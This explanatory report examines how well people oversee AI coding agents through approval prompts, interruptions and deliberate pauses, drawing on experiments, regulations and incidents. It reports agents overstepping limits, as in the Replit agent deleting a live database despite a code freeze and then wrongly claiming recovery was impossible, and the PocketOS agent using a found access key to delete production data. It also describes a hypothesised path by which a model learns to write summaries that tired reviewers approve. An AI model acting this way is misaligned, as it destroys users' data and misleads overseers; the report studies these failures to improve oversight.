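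Agents can help people try some things privately before doing them for real. For example, an agent can fill a copy of a booking page with invented customers and try to break it. This works for software because a copy behaves much like the original. It works badly for a message to a former partner or a letter to a mechanic, because an agent can only guess at the reply and the sender can't take the words back.

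## How well people catch harmful actions when asked to approve them

Many agents ask for permission before they do something that could cause damage, such as deleting a file or running a program. This request, called an approval prompt, lets a person stop that action before it happens.

### What the person sees

The owner of the bicycle shop might spend a morning with an agent that asks for approval before every command. It asks to install a calendar package, run a test, restart the site and run the test again, and each time it waits for the owner to allow or refuse. Then it asks to delete a table called "bookings_old". The prompt shows the table's name but not its contents, which could be nothing at all or the only record of last year's customers.

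Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some products show only a request to allow the action, with no details. Fuller displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, appear mostly for file edits rather than commands.

A short command can also hide what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run any code in that file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that in other cases the information a person needs may not be in the action at all. The shop owner might let the agent make a folder public so that customers can see photographs of bicycles, and an hour later let it save the customer list in the same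 folder. Each action looks reasonable, but together they publish the customers' telephone numbers.

Developers get so many approval prompts that reading each one carefully takes a lot of time. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day. Spending 30 seconds on each takes 50 minutes, while clicking through in two seconds takes just over three minutes. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the careful developer spends about 78 extra hours for each dangerous command. These rates are invented, but they show why clicking through can be sensible for someone whose files are all backed up, while 78 hours of careful reading might be worthwhile for someone working on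 a live customer database.

People behaved much the same way before agents existed. Studies cited in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* found that few users read or understood the permission screens that appear when they install an app, and that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. Research reviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

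Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these and uninformative prompts to 31, with some overlap. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely file one when nothing goes wrong.

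### An experiment with a planted command

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command and published the results in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

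Anthropic reports that 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. With this many testers, chance would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way.

The drop from 17% to 5% in the share of testers who caught the command looks like fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful than the rest. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers missed the command even when it came early. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, failed to understand the command, or seen no reason to care.

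Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this but harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which is weak evidence of inattention because most commands are safe. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and no others would approve 99.9%.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the high rejection rate shows that users are willing to refuse when they can judge a proposal written in plain language. The experienced developers whom Huang and colleagues watched also revised plans readily.

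Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Some of these rules cover every command, and many others cover programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

### How far the result applies

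The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they had less reason to read a command than someone whose customer records it might delete. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment and feedback together roughly doubled the share of people who rejected wrong advice. If real stakes also doubled the share of dangerous commands that people caught, they would still catch only about 27%.

Anthropic also had a reason to want people's catch rate to look low. It published the experiment to justify replacing most approval prompts by default with an automated check, which caught far more of the same commands. The company also chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and a different set might have given a different rate. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted that people tire of approving actions but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection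 against malicious instructions.

Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. An AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are far from typical, so this is not the rate in ordinary use. Still, it suggests that people miss serious mistakes when working with real data.

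Even if the true rate in everyday work were three times the reported 13.6%, it would still be far below 100%, so it would be unwise to rely on approval prompts as the main protection against a destructive command.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced Claude Code users do this more. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

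More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when it matters, and aren't necessarily neglecting oversight.

The reasons people interrupt Claude partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude in 32%, and stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the requirements had changed. People who interrupt for these reasons are following the work, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons.

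The rise from 5% to 9% may also exaggerate how much more closely experienced users watch. Someone who approves each action can object by refusing it, while someone who has switched off the prompts can only interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals.

Longer turns also give people more to object to. Anthropic's later study of expertise found about five actions per message for novices and 12 for experts. If those figures also held for new and experienced users, new users would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times per 100. This is only a rough check, because expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the tool, but it shows that interruptions can rise per turn while falling per action.

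Anthropic offers other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input. Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people discovering the settings. The users who reached 750 sessions had all signed up within the previous five months, so they were unusually heavy users and may have trusted the tool more from the start.

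The agent can also stop to ask the person a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. People can answer a question such as "Should the shop accept Sunday bookings?" much more easily than they can judge a raw command, but this oversight works only if the agent recognises that it should ask.

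Monitoring works best when a person can undo the mistakes. Claude classified nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's developer API and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most of the rest, noticing a mistake a few minutes late may do little harm. But 0.8% is one action in 125, and an agent can take 125 actions in an afternoon.

Automatic approval is therefore probably a reasonable way to supervise much programming work, where people can test the result and restore an earlier version. Users who give up the prompts lose a safeguard that caught about one in seven dangerous commands in the study, but the study didn't measure whether they would catch more by watching and interrupting.

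### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people get worse at supervising agents as they use them, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent well, a person needs to stay alert, keep track of what the agent has done and understand the task. But agents produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and repeated requests for approval wear down attention. The person also does less of the underlying work, and so loses some of the skill needed to recognise mistakes.

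The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a company treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains a model, approvals from tired people will count as much as careful ones. The model could then learn to write confident, simplified summaries that people approve without much thought, which would weaken supervision further. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened in coding agents.

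The central idea appears in Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers factories and aircraft in which a machine does the routine work and a human operator watches for faults. The designer automates the process because people are unreliable, then relies on a person to handle whatever couldn't be automated. A fault usually calls for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average despite being out of practice.

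Bainbridge described several ways in which this arrangement fails:

- Physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does the ability to recall how a process works. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner.
- Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
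- An operator needs time to understand the current situation. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no such time.
- The computer may make decisions faster and with more information than a person can. Nobody can then check in real time that each decision is correct.

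Bainbridge also worried that the first automated systems depended on operators who had once done the work by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can lead a skilled, well-rested developer to approve a bad command because the agent proposed it, so more programming practice wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes.

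In the planted-command experiment, testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which supports the claim about attention. The experiment doesn't show that they lost skill, because that would take far longer than one session. The evidence for skill loss comes from other settings. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of AI-assisted writing and of automation in general, and the students in Balepur and colleagues' trial understood less of the code they had produced with an agent. But those students may never have learned how the code worked, which is different from an expert forgetting.

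Experienced users interrupted more often per turn than less experienced ones, which counts against a simple version of the argument, in which supervising makes people steadily more passive. Coding with an agent also differs from watching a quiet control panel, because a user who interrupts one turn in 11 gets regular practice at noticing problems. Bainbridge similarly argued that operators who deal with frequent alarms keep thinking about the process as part of their normal work.

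However, people mostly interrupt an agent over the direction of its work. They may become better at steering it towards a useful result and worse at noticing one dangerous command among hundreds. The autonomy study also covers months of use, while some of the losses Bainbridge described could take years to appear, or appear only in people who never learned to work without automation.

Better agents could also remove the practice that now keeps users alert. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude may simply have needed less help. But if serious mistakes become rare enough, people will have little reason to watch for them and little practice correcting them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training.

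Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to approve actions in a plan that is already under way. The difference is real, but the rise in interruptions suggests that people adapt to some extent. Whether they adapt fast enough depends on how quickly agents change and how much harm mistakes cause in the meantime.

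### Two databases that agents deleted

Stories about agents destroying data spread quickly and aren't always true. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 denied reports that an agent had deleted the edited footage of a reality series (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). In two other cases, the companies that ran the services confirmed the deletions.

The first happened in July 2025, when the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's agent by building software with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, and had told it not to proceed without human approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

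The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work. Lemkin seems to have believed this at first, although The Stack found that Replit's instructions described how to restore a database. Lemkin later recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

The second case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, the agent, using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test version of the software. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. With a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, the agent deleted the database and made its backups unavailable in nine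 seconds.

PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars. The outage lasted about 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway eventually restored the data from its own copies.

Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It had found an access key on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested with such a key took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests.

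Critics argued that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Its founder, Jer Crane, replied in a comment quoted by Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Crane had written safety rules into the project's settings, but the agent ignored them and the key still worked.

Both agents later wrote apologies and explanations. The Replit agent wrote that it had panicked, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. These statements are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a convincing confession without a reliable record of why it acted.

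Two incidents can't show how often agents destroy data, but they show the limits of requiring approval and of watching an agent work. Lemkin had demanded approval, but the agent acted without it. At PocketOS, a person watching the screen would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion, understand it and react, and probably less, because the request took effect as soon as Railway received it.

An approval prompt for that request might not have helped much either. Abdelwahab published the command, which consists of a web address, an access key, the word "volumeDelete" and an ID. An attentive developer might have stopped at "volumeDelete", but nothing in the command showed that the volume held the live database, and the developer would have thought the agent was working on a test version.

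## When and where a pause is worth its cost

A pause costs something every time an agent stops, but it helps only when the next action is harmful and the person notices. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, c the chance that the person catches it, L the loss they avoid by stopping it, and k the cost of the interruption. The pause pays when

p × c × L > k

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 2,000 would cause a loss of $20,000. A prompt that caught every harmful action would then be worth $10. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 13.6% of the planted commands overall, a rate that would make the prompt worth $1.36. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, which would lower its value to $0.50. Reading a prompt for 15 seconds costs $0.42 if the reader's time is worth $100 an hour. The prompt is worth more than it costs in both cases, but by only eight cents in the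 second.

Small changes in the assumptions would erase those eight cents. At a catch rate of 5%, the prompt is worth its cost only if it takes less than 18 seconds, and someone who has turned to other work may need longer than that just to remember what the agent was doing. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the prompt wouldn't be worth its cost even at a catch rate of 13.6%.

The least certain figure is p. The bicycle shop's owner knows roughly what losing the customer list would cost and how long a prompt takes to read, but not how often the agent makes a serious mistake. Better agents should lower p, which weakens the case for pausing before any given action. But people may also give better agents access to more important things, which raises L.

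As with the trial of the collection service, an owner who counts only the shop's losses and not the customers' will pause too rarely.

### A few pauses before irreversible steps

Most of an agent's mistakes do little harm if someone can undo them. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions for the shop in a morning, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of going wrong. Two of them, deleting old records and emailing every customer, are irreversible. A mistake in either would cost $20,000, while a mistake in any of the other 98 would cost $20, or 12 minutes of repair. The owner can have the agent ask before every action or only before the two irreversible ones, which come late in the morning.

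| | Asking before all 100 actions | Asking before the two irreversible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on prompts | 25 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Cost of that time | $41.67 | $0.83 |
| Chance of catching a harmful action | 5% | 17% |
| Expected loss avoided | $1.05 | $3.40 |

The 17% is the catch rate among testers who saw the dangerous command early in their session. With these figures, two prompts avoid three times as much loss as 100 do, at a fiftieth of the cost. Even if the owner were no more alert with two prompts than with 100 and caught only 5%, the two prompts would avoid a loss of $1.00, nearly as much as the 100 do.

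With two prompts, the owner can also spend longer on each. At a 17% catch rate, each prompt is worth $1.70, or about a minute of attention. That minute could raise the catch rate further if the prompt shows useful details, such as the text of the email and the number of recipients. People seem more willing to refuse a plan written in plain language than a raw command.

This approach requires someone to know which steps are irreversible, and the agent may get that wrong, as the one at PocketOS seems to have done. Having the service that holds the data enforce the pause is safer, because the rule then applies to every deletion, whatever the agent was trying to do. Harm can still build up from steps that each look harmless.

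Some delays need no attention, such as Railway's 48-hour undo period. An owner who missed a deletion would probably notice the next morning that the bookings were gone, so c could be close to 100%, while k is only the inconvenience of keeping old data for two more days. Where an undo period is possible, it probably works better than a prompt. It can't bring back a sent email, but the agent could hold the email for an hour before sending it.

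### When to ask during a task

The timing of a pause matters too. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, which is output per unit of time, from pace, which is how that speed is spread over time. For example, two agents that each build a booking page in a day have the same speed. Their pace differs if one works straight through while the other stops after 20 minutes to show the owner a sketch, then works a little faster to catch up.

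Reichel and colleagues define deliberate pacing as intentionally adjusting when and how an agent proceeds, to give people a real opportunity to oversee it. An agent might stop before carrying out an important decision, wait for a review before starting the next stage, or change when it shows its intermediate results.

Reviewing an agent's decisions afterward can be too late because the agent has already built on them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses a software component, then writes code that depends on it and the tests for that code. By the time a developer sees the choice, changing it may mean redoing much of the work.

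Redoing work takes people less effort now that an agent can do it, but a person still has to check the new version. The shop owner spent four hours reviewing the booking page. If the agent sets up a single calendar and the shop has two mechanics, the owner may have to repeat most of that review. A five-minute question that reliably prevented a second four-hour review would save time on average if the chance of such a mistake were above about 2%. Rework also can't take back what has already reached customers, such as confirmations for two repairs at the same time.

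The agent can also ask too early. Before seeing any work, the owner may not understand what choosing between one calendar and several would mean. As the work proceeds, the owner has more to look at, so c rises. But the agent also builds more on any mistake, so the owner can avoid less of the loss. The figures below are invented and assume that the agent has the calendar wrong.

| When the agent asks | Chance the owner catches the mistake | Hours of work still avoidable | Expected hours saved |
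|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |
| After a first sketch | 70% | 3.5 | 2.45 |
| After it has finished | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |

In this case it is best to ask after the sketch, but the best time depends on the question. The owner can say whether the shop opens on Sundays without seeing a sketch, so the agent might as well ask that at the start.

Pauses at different stages also affect one another. Reichel and colleagues point out that reviewing finished code can't always make up for requirements that never matched what people needed. But frequent interruptions can cause delays without improving the result, so the researchers don't propose a universal set of checkpoints.

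A review of 20 sources, eight of them academic, looked at why people deliberately slow down software development. The reasons included better code, easier maintenance and time to think about ethics. Two sources noted that companies in fast-changing markets sometimes have to move quickly. Apart from those about AI coding, the sources assumed that developers write the code themselves, so that time spent writing is also time spent thinking. Agents separate the writing from the thinking, because an agent can add a feature in minutes while a person still needs time to decide whether it is worth having.

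The review can't show that pausing works, partly because a search for phrases such as "slow software development" will mostly find work by people who favour it. No trials have tested deliberate pacing yet. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions and review afterwards, measuring what developers notice and how much effort, time and rework each arrangement requires. They consider controlled experiments across a whole project too laborious for untested ideas, so some of the evidence will come from repository data, surveys and simulations.

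### What happens when people have to wait

Researchers outside software have tested whether an imposed delay changes decisions. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, put 168 students in pairs. One student in each pair proposed how to split €10, and the other could accept or reject the offer. If the second student rejected it, neither got anything. In half of the pairs, the second student could respond immediately, while in the rest they spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire between seeing the offer and responding.

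Nobody accepted an offer of €1 immediately, but 66% did after the delay. Acceptance of €2 offers rose from 16% to 75%. Three very different questionnaires gave similar results, so the wait itself seems to have mattered. But the exact percentages are uncertain, because each version of the experiment had only 42 people responding to offers, and only some of them got low ones.

A longer wait doesn't always have this effect. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* describes a large internet experiment with the same game and a 24-hour delay. The delay reduced rejections when people played for lottery tickets with large prizes, but not when they played for cash.

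A pause can also change a decision without improving it. Turning down an insulting offer can be a considered choice, and someone who expects the other person's anger to fade can exploit that by offering less. Given how the students in Grimm and Mengel's experiment responded, the most profitable offer was €5 without the delay and €1 with it.

US laws that make people wait before they can collect a handgun provide evidence from a higher-stakes setting. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) used every change in state waiting-period laws since 1970 to estimate that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%. They found further support in a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a wait in some states.

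A later estimate is much smaller. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates a reduction of about 1% in gun homicides (95% interval from 13% fewer to 14% more) and 2% in gun suicides (9% fewer to 6% more). The original 17% is outside the newer interval for homicides.

Other researchers are more confident about suicides. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes a reduction of 7 to 11%, and *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* (2026) cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of an effect. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* (2024) calls the evidence on homicides limited. It also notes that a waiting period gives police time to look into the buyer, so buyers' second thoughts may not explain all of any effect.

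None of these studies involved AI. In most of them, people probably had strong feelings about the decision, and waiting gave those feelings time to fade. The closest parallel is someone who asks an assistant for an angry message to a former partner or a letter dismissing the mechanic. A tool that held such a message for ten minutes might well prevent some regret and cause very little inconvenience.

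A pause is probably less useful to a developer who is approving the sixtieth command of the day. The developer isn't angry, and after ten minutes would know no more about the command and probably be more impatient. Shaw and Nave found that people with only 30 seconds per question corrected fewer wrong answers. That is a reason not to rush people, but it doesn't show that making them wait helps. For routine approvals, a clearer description of what will happen would probably help more than a delay.

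### What rules and guidance require

The best-known legal requirement, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

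Many agents fall outside this requirement. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws, or if its intended use is in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk. Coding and marketing agents aren't high-risk merely because of the work they do, though other rules apply to them. If the bicycle shop were in the EU, Article 14 would cover an agent that ranked applicants for a mechanic's job, but not the one that built its booking page.

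The requirement doesn't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt report in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap in how the Act divides responsibility for oversight. The provider must either build oversight into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people with enough training and authority. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put complex oversight measures into practice, which would leave the organisation closest to the agent's actions with the vaguest duty. A regulator might read the duty to follow instructions more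 broadly.

They also doubt that the usual tools suit agents. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none once an agent has emailed every customer.

Article 14 deals mainly with whether people can intervene, and much less with when they should. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries addressed that question in guidance that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They concluded that people can't approve every action in a long task, so organisations should define when a person decides, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. They added that organisations can relax approvals once an agent has proved reliable.

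Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, similarly asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

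This guidance fits the cost test fairly well, since risk depends on both p and L, and reversibility lowers L. The advice to relax approvals needs more care. Suppose an agent's good record shows that only one action in 20,000 is harmful. With a catch rate of 17% and a possible loss of $20,000, a prompt is worth 17 cents, which is less than it costs. If the same agent could cause a loss of $2 million, the prompt would still be worth $17. A good record is therefore a reason to drop approvals for ordinary actions well before dropping them for those that could do the most damage.

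### When the person who approved takes the blame

Requiring approval can also make someone a scapegoat for a failure that nobody could realistically have caught. If people catch 5% of dangerous commands, 95 out of 100 would have approved the same one, but the log names only the person who did. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in four other countries have warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

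Responsibility for an agent is often divided among the company that trained the model, the one that built the agent and the one that uses it, which Gardhouse and colleagues call a many-hands problem. When it is hard to say which company was at fault, people may be tempted to blame whoever clicked "approve", even if someone else gave the agent too much access or designed an approval prompt that hid the consequences.

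The temptation also distorts the cost test. A prompt that people never read has a c of zero and prevents nothing. But a company still has a reason to keep it if the prompt lowers the company's expected legal costs by more than the 42 cents of staff time it uses.

This is a good argument against counting every approval as oversight, but a weaker one for removing people altogether. Someone still has to decide what an agent may do, and that person usually has the time and information to decide well. A company can also test its approvals by occasionally showing staff harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers. If staff miss nearly all of them, the safeguard doesn't work, and the company has little reason to blame the next person who misses a real one.

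### People who intend harm

Agents also shorten the time between intention and action for people who want to cause harm. These people won't choose to pause, because the loss falls on someone else.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that software makers had been fixing weaknesses at record rates, but that cyberattacks had not yet risen to match. By November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers' agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, kept going after failures and cost little to run.

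The NCSC gave no figure for the rise, and said that the weaknesses were all familiar and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) similarly predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but is unlikely to change their goals.

Speed and cost alone can change who is worth attacking. An attacker who expects to gain $10 from the average small website won't take an afternoon to attack each one, but might well spend a few cents on it. The bicycle shop may have been safe mainly because nobody took the time to look. According to the NCSC, a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes.

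Attackers won't pause voluntarily, so someone else has to slow them down. Companies that run AI models can do this by refusing suspicious requests or holding them for review. But the NCSC attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to cheap open models and illegally resold access. An attacker can run an open model on their own computer, where no company can refuse or delay their requests.

That leaves the targets to do much of the defending. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. The attacks are also easy to detect for now, although future tools may be stealthier. Some pauses that protect against a careless agent also protect against an intruder. For example, a 48-hour undo period limits the damage from a deletion, whoever requested it, but it doesn't help if data is stolen.

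David Chismon, an NCSC official, has warned that automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on, so attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. A defensive agent that acts without approval might cut off real customers by mistake, but one that waits for approval gives the intruder more time. If the agent waits, k includes any damage the intruder does during the wait, which could be far more than 42 cents.

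The answer again depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. If the shop's security software detects an intruder at night, it can take the booking page offline immediately and ask the owner in the morning. If the alarm were false, the shop would lose a few bookings, but customers could still telephone.
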